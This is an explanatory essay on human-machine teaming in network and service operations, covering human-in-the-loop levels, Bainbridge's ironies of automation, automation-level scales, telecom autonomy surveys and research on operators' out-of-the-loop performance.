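# Human-Machine Teaming and the Handover of Oversight in Network and Software Control

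## Automated control and the people who supervise it

Human-machine teaming is the study and design of work that people and automated systems do together. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) define it in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. In computer networks and large software services, software now makes many decisions that engineers used to make, such as how fast to send data, which path it follows, and which servers take on the load when others fail. Operators, the engineers who remain responsible for the result, have been shifting from making changes to approving them, and then to watching a machine make them.

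Each of those moves hands over some oversight, and the handover can go wrong even when the software is good. Researchers who studied chemical plants and cockpits described the main difficulty in the 1980s. It starts with what the machine does and the person's role while the machine does it.

### Two control loops

A control loop, such as the one in a thermostat, repeatedly measures a system, decides what to change and changes it. For loops in computing, engineers often use a template from autonomic computing, a name IBM introduced in 2001. The name alludes to the autonomic nervous system, which, as Huebscher and McCann explain, adjusts pupils, digestion and breathing without conscious attention. The IBM researchers Kephart and Chess described the aim in 2003 as building systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. The template is called MAPE-K after its four steps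 (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge they share. The diagram in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows these parts as an "autonomic manager" attached to a "managed element", the system being controlled.

For example, a controller might set the sending rate of one connection across a link with a capacity of 100 megabits a second. Every five milliseconds, it uses the receiver's acknowledgements to measure packet delay and loss (monitor). It compares the delay with the shortest it has recorded on this path, since a growing gap suggests that packets are queuing (analyse). It then picks a new rate (plan) and spaces out the next packets to match (execute). The knowledge consists of the recorded delays, any limits an engineer has set and the rule that turns measurements into rates. In a learned controller, that rule comes from training on data rather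 than from a programmer. One bad decision does little harm because the next can correct it five milliseconds later. If the sender overshoots the link's capacity by 10 megabits a second for that long, it adds 50,000 bits to the queue, which delays packets by half a millisecond.

The second example is AI Operator, an agent that uses a language model to answer alerts in a data centre. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe it in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper on site reliability engineering (the company's name for the work of keeping its services running). When an alert arrives (monitor), the agent investigates logs, the state of the system and dependent jobs in parallel, and tests hypotheses about the cause (analyse). It then selects a mitigation, an action that stops or reduces the harm of a fault (plan). One common mitigation is to drain a cell, which means taking a group of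 servers off the load balancer's list so that traffic goes elsewhere.

The agent has no direct access to the commands that execute the drain, so it must go through a separate control program, Actus. Actus checks that enough capacity remains, that the action concerns an open incident and that no other action conflicts with it. It also performs a dry run, which predicts the effect without changing anything. After the drain, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the loop ends; otherwise, a new investigation begins. AI Operator draws on playbooks and examples of how human experts handled similar incidents.

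Each cycle of this loop takes minutes, and a single cycle can have serious consequences. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a drain that carries little risk under normal conditions may carry a high risk during a regional peak, when the cells that receive the traffic have little spare capacity. Engineers call the amount of a system that a wrong action could damage its blast radius. A mistaken drain during a peak has a much larger blast radius than a wrong rate on one connection.

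### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "in the loop" comes from control theory. Norman (1989) explains in *The "Problem" of Automation* that a person who runs equipment by hand compares its actual state with the desired state and corrects the difference, and is therefore part of the loop. When automation makes those corrections, the person becomes a supervisor and is "out of the loop". Current usage divides Norman's "out of the loop" into three cases. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody watches in real time. The difference matters when reading older literature, because a pilot supervising a working autopilot was out of the loop for Norman but would be on the loop today.

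The data-centre agent can run in any of the three ways. For critical operations, AI Operator proposes a mitigation that an engineer must approve. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes another Google assistant as a "human-in-the-loop copilot" in a simulated outage. In a Google Cloud walk-through with the same tool, the model classifies the symptoms and chooses its proposal from a closed set of standard mitigations, such as draining traffic, rolling back, restarting or adding capacity.

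For minor incidents, AI Operator acts without asking, which puts the engineer on the loop. Engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every action in progress, block new ones or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone. But if an agent drains a cell at four in the morning and nobody reads the notification until breakfast, the engineer is out of the loop in practice, even though the design places them on it. The engineer's role can also change from one action to the next, because Actus turns a request to act alone into a request for approval when it detects elevated risk or an abnormal state in production.

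Having an engineer approve each action of the sending-rate controller is impractical. The controller makes a decision every five milliseconds, or 720,000 an hour, so an engineer who spent two seconds on one proposal would hold up 400 decisions. An engineer on the loop can't follow individual decisions either, but can monitor total loss and delay across thousands of connections and switch back to an older controller. Engineers can still exercise approval in a slower loop around the fast one, where they review the controller's performance over days or weeks, decide whether to retrain it or tighten its limits, and release a new version. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which loop is meant.

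### From control centres to language-model agents

For decades, experts in control centres ran telecommunication networks through operations support systems, which collected alarms and performance figures. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) recounts that these experts analysed incidents and applied changes by predefined procedures, which worked while networks changed slowly. Scripts made the routine parts repeatable, but only in situations their writers had foreseen. Software-defined networking then separated the decisions about where traffic goes from the equipment that forwards it, so that a central program could make them. Network function virtualisation replaced dedicated appliances with software on shared infrastructure. Intent-based networking let operators declare an outcome and leave the management system to find the configuration, though people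 still wrote most of the logic in these systems.

Machine learning was first used mainly in an advisory role, predicting traffic or flagging anomalies, and later became part of the control loops. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, distinguish an era of rules and scripts, an era of programmable and data-driven control, and the present era of language models. In their account, language models interpret what operators want, gather evidence and draft changes, while controllers, checks and authorisation outside the model handle execution. AI Operator, which has run on thousands of incidents, follows this division, although no person has to approve its actions when the incident is minor. Older methods also remain in use, and Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a companion post to the Google white paper, see no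 need to replace conventional automation that already works. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a system's degree of automation is a poor guide to whether it should be trusted to change a live network. One reason, given by Belter and Głąbowski, is that a loop that raises throughput and another that saves energy can each act sensibly and still degrade the network together.

### What teaming adds to automation

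Automation only has to do its task, but teaming adds requirements for how the machine works with people. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two of them. Observability lets users see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and directability lets them redirect it smoothly when they see a need. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, lists predictability as a separate requirement.

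In the cell-drain example, an observable agent shows which cell it suspects and on what evidence. If the agent is predictable, the engineer knows beforehand that it will drain the cell rather than restart it, and what it will try if the drain fails. If it is directable, the engineer can tell it to investigate last night's software release without shutting it down. AI Operator partly meets these requirements by displaying its reasoning step by step and letting the engineer comment on each step or redirect the investigation. The sending-rate controller needs simpler features, such as a plot of the rate against its limits, a known response to a doubling of the delay, and a cap that takes effect immediately.

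*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its requirements for both people and machines on how people cooperate. Partners enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and signal before dropping out. They also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, which takes effort to maintain. During an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander telephone a staff officer to check that the officer had noticed an event on the shared display, because the display couldn't show who had seen what. A machine partner would similarly need to track what the operator has noticed or misread.

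Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully into a compact to work with people as a team. They imagined future agents joining a team in the way a young child or a novice does. Part of that judgement is now out of date, because language models converse far better than anything available then, but a model that converses well may still lack an accurate picture of what the operator knows. Their observation that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable still holds. Operators may have to relearn how a controller behaves each time a retrained version is released, whereas they can learn a fixed rule once.

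### Tool or teammate

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the teammate model altogether and wants designers to build "supertools", powerful appliances under human control. In his view, talk of teammates suggests shared agency, which blurs responsibility. It also encourages designers to imitate human company, and users to rely on the machine too much or reject it too readily. A tool should give predictable results and make clear who used it.

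Johnson and colleagues want nearly the reverse, with robots that behave less like teleoperated tools and more like interdependent teammates. They argue that assigning each piece of a job to a person or a machine ignores how the pieces depend on one another. Draining a cell is safe only if the neighbouring cells have spare capacity, and a colleague may be about to take one of those cells down for maintenance. Somebody has to manage that dependency, even if the tasks look cleanly divided.

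Experiments on "human-AI teams" don't settle the matter, partly because many of the teams look like a person with a tool. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers. The largest group, with 18 experiments, covers what they call AI assistants, where the machine recommends and then one person decides. Games were the most common application. They doubt that findings transfer between types of team, and it is even more doubtful that the findings transfer to a network company's control room.

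Despite their different vocabularies, both camps want machines whose behaviour people can predict and control. They differ over initiative, meaning whether the machine should speak up unasked, and over responsibility. The teaming side has the better case on initiative, for reasons the accidents Norman describes illustrate, but Shneiderman has the better case on responsibility, because a program cannot be held accountable for an outage. Google's design borrows from both. The agent investigates on its own initiative and takes comments from engineers, but fixed rules under human control limit what it can do, and every action is recorded under the agent's own identity.

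### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people left to supervise it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks.

The argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These include the rare, hard cases, and the designers may have provided little support for them. In practice, the operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the machine and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

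Operators need practice to take over from automation. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

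Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must act on an alarm at once has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators must therefore rely on alarms, which leaves the problem of noticing when the alarms fail. The company also asks operators to check the decisions of a controller it installed because the controller decides better than they do. Nobody can check those decisions in real time. An operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was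 inadequate in the first place, it is unclear on what basis. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge based this argument on other people's experiments and on observations of plants, but did not estimate how far performance drops; later researchers measured that. The argument applies only partly to the sending-rate controller. Nobody ever set a connection's rate by hand every five milliseconds, so the controller takes away no manual skill, but operators can still lose their understanding of how traffic behaves, and the monitoring problem applies in full. The cell drain is much closer to Bainbridge's plant, because engineers learn from routine incidents and Google wants its agents to handle those first.

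Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive, and that engineers should instead design limits and curate test data for the agents. Yet AI Operator escalates to a human whenever it cannot identify the cause or the case falls outside its safe boundaries, which is the arrangement Bainbridge described. The agent passes on its whole investigation, which helps the engineer understand the current problem but gives them no practice.

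### Norman's reply

Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted this description of the problems but blamed them on poor feedback rather than too much automation.

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight an autopilot quietly corrected for the growing imbalance from a fuel leak. That crew caught the problem because the second officer's remark about an odd gauge reading prompted the captain to look around, and he noticed that the control wheel had turned.

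Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. Norman reasoned that because a person's silence can produce the same failure, automation itself is not the cause.

In a thought experiment, a captain hands control to either an autopilot or the first officer. From the captain's point of view, both are automation. But a first officer who had to correct harder and harder would probably say so and wonder aloud why, while the autopilot gave no sign of its increasing corrections. Norman attributed this to automation being capable enough to take over routine work, but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. Designers understandably leave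 out the feedback because the equipment works without it.

Bainbridge had anticipated part of this argument, observing that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it and calling for automation that monitors unusual movements. Norman's own evidence also shows that making information available is not enough. In both autopilot cases, the control wheel had moved in plain view. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer also missed the wheel's movement, despite having read the accident report. Norman thought that more alarms would not help and that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that commented the way a good crew member does. Language models have made such comments much easier to produce, but deciding what warrants an interruption is still hard. The general claim that better feedback helps has held up reasonably well. The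 National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review of 15 studies that found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the problems people have when they are out of the loop.

Feedback cannot replace practice. Suppose an agent drains one failing cell on Monday, another on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday. Each alert clears, but the service has less spare capacity each time. Under Norman's remedy, the agent would report on Tuesday that the drains are recurring and spare capacity is shrinking, giving the operator a day to act instead of a minute. Knowing what to do with that day depends on having dealt with a capacity shortage before.

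## Choosing which functions to hand over and how far

A team that wants to automate a job such as incident response has to split it into functions and decide how far to automate each one, because software may do one part well and another badly. Suppose an agent names the faulty cell correctly in 95% of incidents but chooses the right mitigation in only 55%. If the team set one level of supervision to suit the 75% average, its engineers would check the diagnoses more than necessary and the mitigations too little.

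Success rates alone aren't enough to decide how far to hand over a function, because some failures do more harm than others. A wrong diagnosis that an engineer rejects may waste ten minutes, but wrongly draining a cell at the evening peak could overload the remaining cells.

### Splitting the job

A team can start by dividing the work into the steps of the control loop, then divide most of those steps further. For the cell drain, a team might list nine functions: notice the abnormal error rate, collect logs and recent changes, find the probable cause, choose a mitigation, check spare capacity elsewhere, approve the drain, change the load balancer's list, confirm that the errors have stopped, and decide when to bring the traffic back. The last function is easy to forget, but if an agent drains cells and nobody is responsible for restoring them, spare capacity shrinks with every incident.

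A good test of the split is whether a person could check each function's output on its own. "Handle the incident" fails this test, but "name the cell that is causing the errors" passes. The functions also depend on one another, as Johnson and colleagues warned they would in any division of work. For example, a capacity check may be out of date by the time an engineer approves the drain, so the software has to repeat it just before acting.

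Automating only the early functions can help. Google gave its engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident but left every action to them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this cut the average time to mitigation by 10% in controlled comparisons. They credit another tool, which assembles the evidence for each incident on one screen, with a cut of roughly 44%, but that figure covers only the incidents the tool supports, and they don't describe a controlled comparison for it.

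### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels, in the form that later researchers usually quote, are as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
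4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

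The person is in the loop up to level 5. At levels 6 and 7, the person is on the loop, but only if somebody is watching. Level 6 resembles approval, but the system goes ahead unless the engineer vetoes the action in time, so it may act before the engineer has seen the message.

These levels mainly describe how people and computers choose and carry out actions. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the idea to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level at each stage. Google's AI Alert, for example, spends about two minutes collecting and interpreting evidence before an alert reaches an engineer, but it cannot change anything. By contrast, a script that restarts a server every night acts without human approval and gathers and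 analyses no information.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, and revises the level. Parasuraman and his colleagues accepted a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but advised caution about automating the choice of action when a wrong choice could have serious consequences.

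### Three scales side by side

Industry scales reduce these distinctions to one number. TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies and their suppliers, defines six levels for networks. Google published five levels for service operation in May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues published five steps of "control delegation" in August. The table aligns the three scales by how much of the four stages the machine performs.

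| The machine's part in the four stages | TM Forum | Google | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 0, manual: the system only assists with monitoring | L0, manual: people investigate, approve and carry out | C0, manual: the system offers information or scripted help, and people select and approve every substantive action |
| Gathers and analyses | 1, assisted: the system runs preset, repetitive subtasks | L1, assisted: the system monitors and investigates; people approve and carry out | C0, or C1 if the system proposes an action |
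| Gathers, analyses and proposes, then carries out after approval | 2, partial: closed loops run some parts of the network under set conditions | L2, partial: a person approves each plan and the system carries it out | C1, human in the loop: the system proposes and a person approves |
| All four in routine cases | 3, conditional: loops in some domains adjust to changing conditions | L3, high: the system also handles approval in well-defined cases | C2, supervised: the system handles routine tasks and escalates unusual or risky ones |
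| All four over a wide scope | 4, high: predictive loops work across domains | L4, full: the system plans several steps, tries alternatives and sees the incident through | C3, high delegation: the system acts without approval for each action, within explicit constraints |
| All four, while people set the goals | 5, full: loops cover all services and domains | No equivalent | C4, self-governing: the system runs a declared domain under high-level human intent |

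The match is approximate and weakest for TM Forum. TM Forum's levels depend largely on how much of the network the automatic loops cover, while Google's depend on who approves and who acts. An engineer therefore can't tell from a TM Forum level whether a particular action will wait for approval. The same level number can also mean different things on the two scales. At TM Forum's level 1, the machine executes a routine task that people have specified, whereas at Google's L1 the machine investigates and people act. Level 4 is the top of Google's scale but not of TM Forum's.

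### Five axes instead of one ladder

Zhang and colleagues object to rating systems on any single scale, because a system's abilities and its authority don't rise together. They use five separate axes, including control delegation, and illustrate them with profiles of an alarm system that uses SNMP, a standard protocol for querying network devices; B4, which steers traffic across the network between Google's data centres; and a language-model assistant that drafts configuration changes.

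| Axis and its steps | Alarm system | B4 | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic: D0 fixed rules, D1 explicit policies or optimisation, D2 learned rules, D3 planning ahead | D0 | D1 | D2 |
| Adaptability: A0 fixed, A1 adjustable by people, A2 periodic updates from data, A3 continuous self-adjustment | A0 | A1 | No rating |
| Knowledge: K0 raw measurements, K1 current state, K2 models of how the network behaves, K3 outside sources and known limits of the models | K0–K1 | K2 | K3 |
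| Control delegation: C0 to C4, as above | C0–C1 | C2 | C0–C1 |
| Interface: I0 device commands, I1 central tools, I2 desired outcomes, I3 conversation | I1 | I1 | I3 |

The assistant rates higher than B4 on decision logic, knowledge and interface, yet it has no more authority than the alarm system. B4 may act by itself because it optimises explicit objectives within a limited scope, using a model of its own domain. Ranking the systems only by "intelligence" or only by autonomy would omit information an engineer needs about the assistant.

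A higher step isn't always better. An optimiser can be easier to audit than a learned controller, and a formal statement of the desired outcome can be safer than a conversation because software can check the statement for errors. Zhang and colleagues add that rollback and escalation limit the damage from a weak controller but can't make up for knowledge it lacks.

The mismatch is larger for the learned sending-rate controller. Its knowledge would be K0 or K1, since it covers little more than recent delays and losses, but its delegation would be at least C2 because nobody approves its decisions. This is acceptable because each decision affects one connection for five milliseconds. Harm per action isn't one of the five axes, so a team can use the framework to find a gap between a system's knowledge and its delegation, but needs other criteria to set the level of delegation.

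### Do the scales help designers?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent two decades studying operators in realistic simulators, reject levels-of-automation scales as a guide to design. Researchers had hoped to use the level of automation to predict operators' performance, workload and situation awareness, but the two argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these predictions fail in complex workplaces.

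Their main evidence comes from a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Only four used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. As automation increased, routine performance improved among airline pilots and worsened among military staff doing tasks outside their expertise. The other three experiments showed no relationship between automation and routine performance. Among the nuclear operators, situation awareness improved with more automation, although it is usually predicted to decline.

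This is good evidence against applying the student results directly to a control room, but weaker evidence that levels have no effect there. There were only five experiments, and the analysis ranked outcomes by statistical significance, so a score of zero may just mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about that ranking method.

Their examples from practice are harder to dismiss. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies around a simple hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that can't be ranked from lowest to highest. In oil drilling, a technical group had reviewed the scales over five or six meetings, but when a speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found them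 useful, nobody said yes. Levels also don't address questions that designers must answer, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate agents or a single one that coordinates them, and which crew member should talk to it.

David Kaber defends the scales in the position paper that Jamieson and Skraaning were answering. By their account, he accepts that the experiments conflict but finds the scales handy, wants researchers to make them finer, and sees no better replacement to offer designers. He also cites the carmakers' standard for levels of driving automation as a sign that the scales are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model that predicts poorly is a bad basis for safety-critical design, even without a replacement. They also note that the driving standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, both of which can control the car.

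The critics are right about prediction, but the scales are easier to defend as a way to record and enforce permissions, which requires no theory of human performance. Google's Actus program can block an action that lacks approval because L2 and L3 have definite meanings in software. A level is useful for this purpose if it applies to one action under stated conditions, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer who approves the action understands it.

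### Where network companies stood in late 2026

TM Forum has a tool that lets network companies score themselves on its 0-to-5 scale, one function at a time. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* combines scores from 45 companies between 2024 and 2026. The averages were 3.9 for energy efficiency, 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for network change management, which covers changes to equipment and configuration. Bain attributes the low change management score to old support systems from many vendors and to data scattered across departments.

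Companies choose which functions to score, so these averages probably flatter them. Across all functions and domains, Bain puts most companies at level 1 to 2. Other surveys disagree by a level or more:

- TM Forum's report of March 2026 put most companies between levels 2 and 3, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In its survey, 21% of respondents reported level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.
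- IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, which draws on research with TM Forum, gives an average of 1.9 across network domains, with 6% of companies reporting level 4.
- Accenture, which Fierce Network also cites, found 79% of companies at level 0 or 1.

All of these figures depend at least partly on companies' own judgement, and TM Forum has concluded that its tool is too subjective and is revising it.

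TM Forum also validates some scores, which makes them more reliable, but each validation covers a narrow function, so a "level 4" announcement is hard to interpret without knowing which function it covers. China Mobile's Henan and Guangdong subsidiaries reached 4.0 for faults in their IP networks. The Thai company AIS rose from 3.2 to 3.8 for radio faults between October 2024 and November 2025. TM Forum awarded 35 certificates to 21 networks at its Asian event that month, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025), and more than 35 at the 2026 event, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). In November 2026, the Malaysian network company DNB announced a level 4 validation for radio fault management, as Tanner reports in *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*.

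Targets are well ahead of these results. Telefónica aims for level 4 and has included its roadmap in its 2026–30 plan, though its national markets are moving at different rates, according to Le Maistre's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026). Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) reports that more than 60% of companies plan to reach level 3 or higher by 2028. In Accenture's study, only 22% expected to reach level 4 by 2030.

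Of the four stages, network companies have handed over more of the gathering and analysis than of the choosing and acting. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes companies deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with execution without people as a longer-term ambition. Some networks already act on their own where each action is small. T-Mobile's automated network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, Fierce Network reports, far more than engineers could have approved one by one.

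### Setting a level for two actions

Five criteria help to determine how far to hand over a particular action. The first is its blast radius, or how much it could affect if it goes wrong. The second is reversibility, or how quickly and completely someone can undo it. The third is how long the system can wait before the harm grows. The fourth is frequency, because common actions take more attention to approve and leave more past cases to test against. The fifth is how easily people can predict the result beforehand and recognise a bad result afterwards.

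An engineer can usually reverse the first action, "move traffic off a cell", in minutes by putting the cell back on the load balancer's list. It happens often, and users may be seeing errors while the system waits for approval. The main check is whether the remaining cells can carry the extra load. Suppose five equal cells share the traffic and the team wants none to run above 90% of capacity. At night each cell runs at 60%, so draining one raises the other four to 75%. At the evening peak each runs at 85%, and draining one would push the other four to 106%, which could overload them all. The limit is a starting load of 72%, which would bring the remaining four to exactly 90%.

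The blast radius therefore changes with the time of day, and so should the level. Below 72%, with an open incident and no other drain in progress, the system can drain the cell by itself and notify the engineer, which is Google's L3 and step C2. Above 72%, it should ask first, which is L2 and C1. A second drain on the same service within a day or two should also require approval, even if the calculation still allows it, because repeated drains suggest a cause that draining won't fix.

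The second action, "change a routing policy", alters the rules for which routes a network accepts, prefers and announces to its neighbours. An engineer can restore the old rules, but neighbouring networks may already have redirected their traffic, and a bad change can cut off the connection the engineer needs to make the repair. One wrong line can affect every route the rule matches. Most of these changes are planned, so there are hours or days to review them. They are fairly rare and differ from one another, which leaves few comparable cases to test on. A simulation can check paths inside the company's own network but can't reliably predict how other networks will respond.

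These ratings point to L2 and C1. The system can gather the evidence, draft the change and do a dry run. Once an engineer approves the change, the system can apply it to a few routers at a time. L2 may be the right permanent level for a routing policy, although Google treats it partly as a short stage on the way to L3. Undoing the change is a separate function and can have a higher level. If test traffic stops arriving after the change, the system should restore the old rules without waiting for anyone, because those rules were working minutes earlier and the engineer may have lost access.

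Time and frequency determine the minimum level at which the function can keep up, while reversibility, blast radius and ease of checking determine the maximum level that is safe. Because the criteria set different limits, they shouldn't be averaged into one score. For the routing policy, the minimum is low because people could do the whole job by hand, and the maximum is L2. For the sending-rate controller, the minimum is very high because no one can approve its decisions one by one. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level is suitable and the team has to change the action itself, for example by capping the rate or applying the change to one connection in a hundred.

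Where the floor is below the ceiling, the team has a choice of levels, and the highest safe one isn't always the best. Requiring engineers to approve every night-time drain interrupts their sleep and delays the repair. Automating every drain deprives them of the routine cases that, as Bainbridge argued, teach them to handle difficult ones. A team could reasonably automate drains at night and have engineers carry out some of the daytime ones themselves, when a few minutes' delay does little harm and a colleague is there to help.

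## Predicting how operators perform after they step back

A team that automates its night-time drains soon learns how much faster its alerts clear. It takes much longer to learn whether its engineers can still cope when the agent stops working or drains the wrong cell, because such failures are rare. Researchers have used experiments to predict both outcomes. The results show fairly consistently that automation improves performance when it works, but they conflict on how well people perform when it fails. Most of the experiments tested students on simplified tasks.

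### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

Operators who have stepped back from a task often notice faults more slowly than those doing it themselves, and may not know how to correct them. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), list four parts of it. Operators miss changes after long periods of monitoring (loss of vigilance), trust the controller too much (complacency), and lose their grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next (loss of situation awareness). Their manual skills also decay.

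Kaber and Endsley use "out of the loop" as broadly as Norman did. They apply it even to a person who accepts or rejects a computer's proposals, since that person no longer controls the process directly. An engineer who approves every drain is in the loop by today's definition but can still have the out-of-the-loop problem. Keeping an approval step therefore doesn't ensure that the engineer could take over.

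In an early experiment on the problem, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, as participants followed the program's decisions instead of working out their own. If that's right, giving an engineer more data may not be enough, because the engineer still hasn't had to reason with it.

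Kaber and Endsley hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people involved. They tested ten levels of automation by having 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer returned control to the students three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students about the state of the task. Students cleared the most boxes when they set the strategy and the computer carried it out, and did worse when they and the computer devised the strategy together.

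*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) used the same ten levels and found that automating the execution of a task helped during normal operation but made recovery harder after a failure. Recovery is probably even harder for an engineer on call, who may have gone six months without seeing the agent fail, whereas a student in the experiment who has lost the automation twice in ten minutes can expect to lose it again.

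### What the 18 experiments found

The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning used in their case against automation scales was designed to test whether more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

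The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by "degree of automation". A condition ranked higher if the machine did more within one of the four stages, or if it helped at a later stage. For the cell drain, an agent that names the faulty cell would rank above one that only collects logs, and an agent that also recommends the drain would rank higher still. This method can't compare a machine that does a lot at an early stage with one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

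The researchers then ranked the same conditions by their results, giving two conditions a tie if they didn't differ significantly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The averages were as follows.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
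| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All the results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the first is strong. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they covered only effects in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the p-values for failure performance and situation awareness would be about 0.06 and 0.10. In the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, it got worse with more automation in five, had almost no relationship to automation in three and improved in one.

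Tau also measures how consistently results move in one direction, not how far, so a team can't use a tau of −0.34 to work out whether its engineers will need two extra minutes or forty.

### From analysing to choosing

For a team dividing up a job, the most useful result came from the six experiments that included both automation that helped people analyse a situation and automation that helped them choose an action. In those six, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The meta-analysis concluded that the risk rises most when automation goes from helping with analysis to helping choose an action.

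An engineer who chooses between draining a cell and rolling back a release must think about spare capacity, recent changes and what each action would do. People also remember information better when they have produced it themselves. When the agent makes the choice, the engineer can skip that thinking and so may know less about the service if the agent fails and the engineer has to take over.

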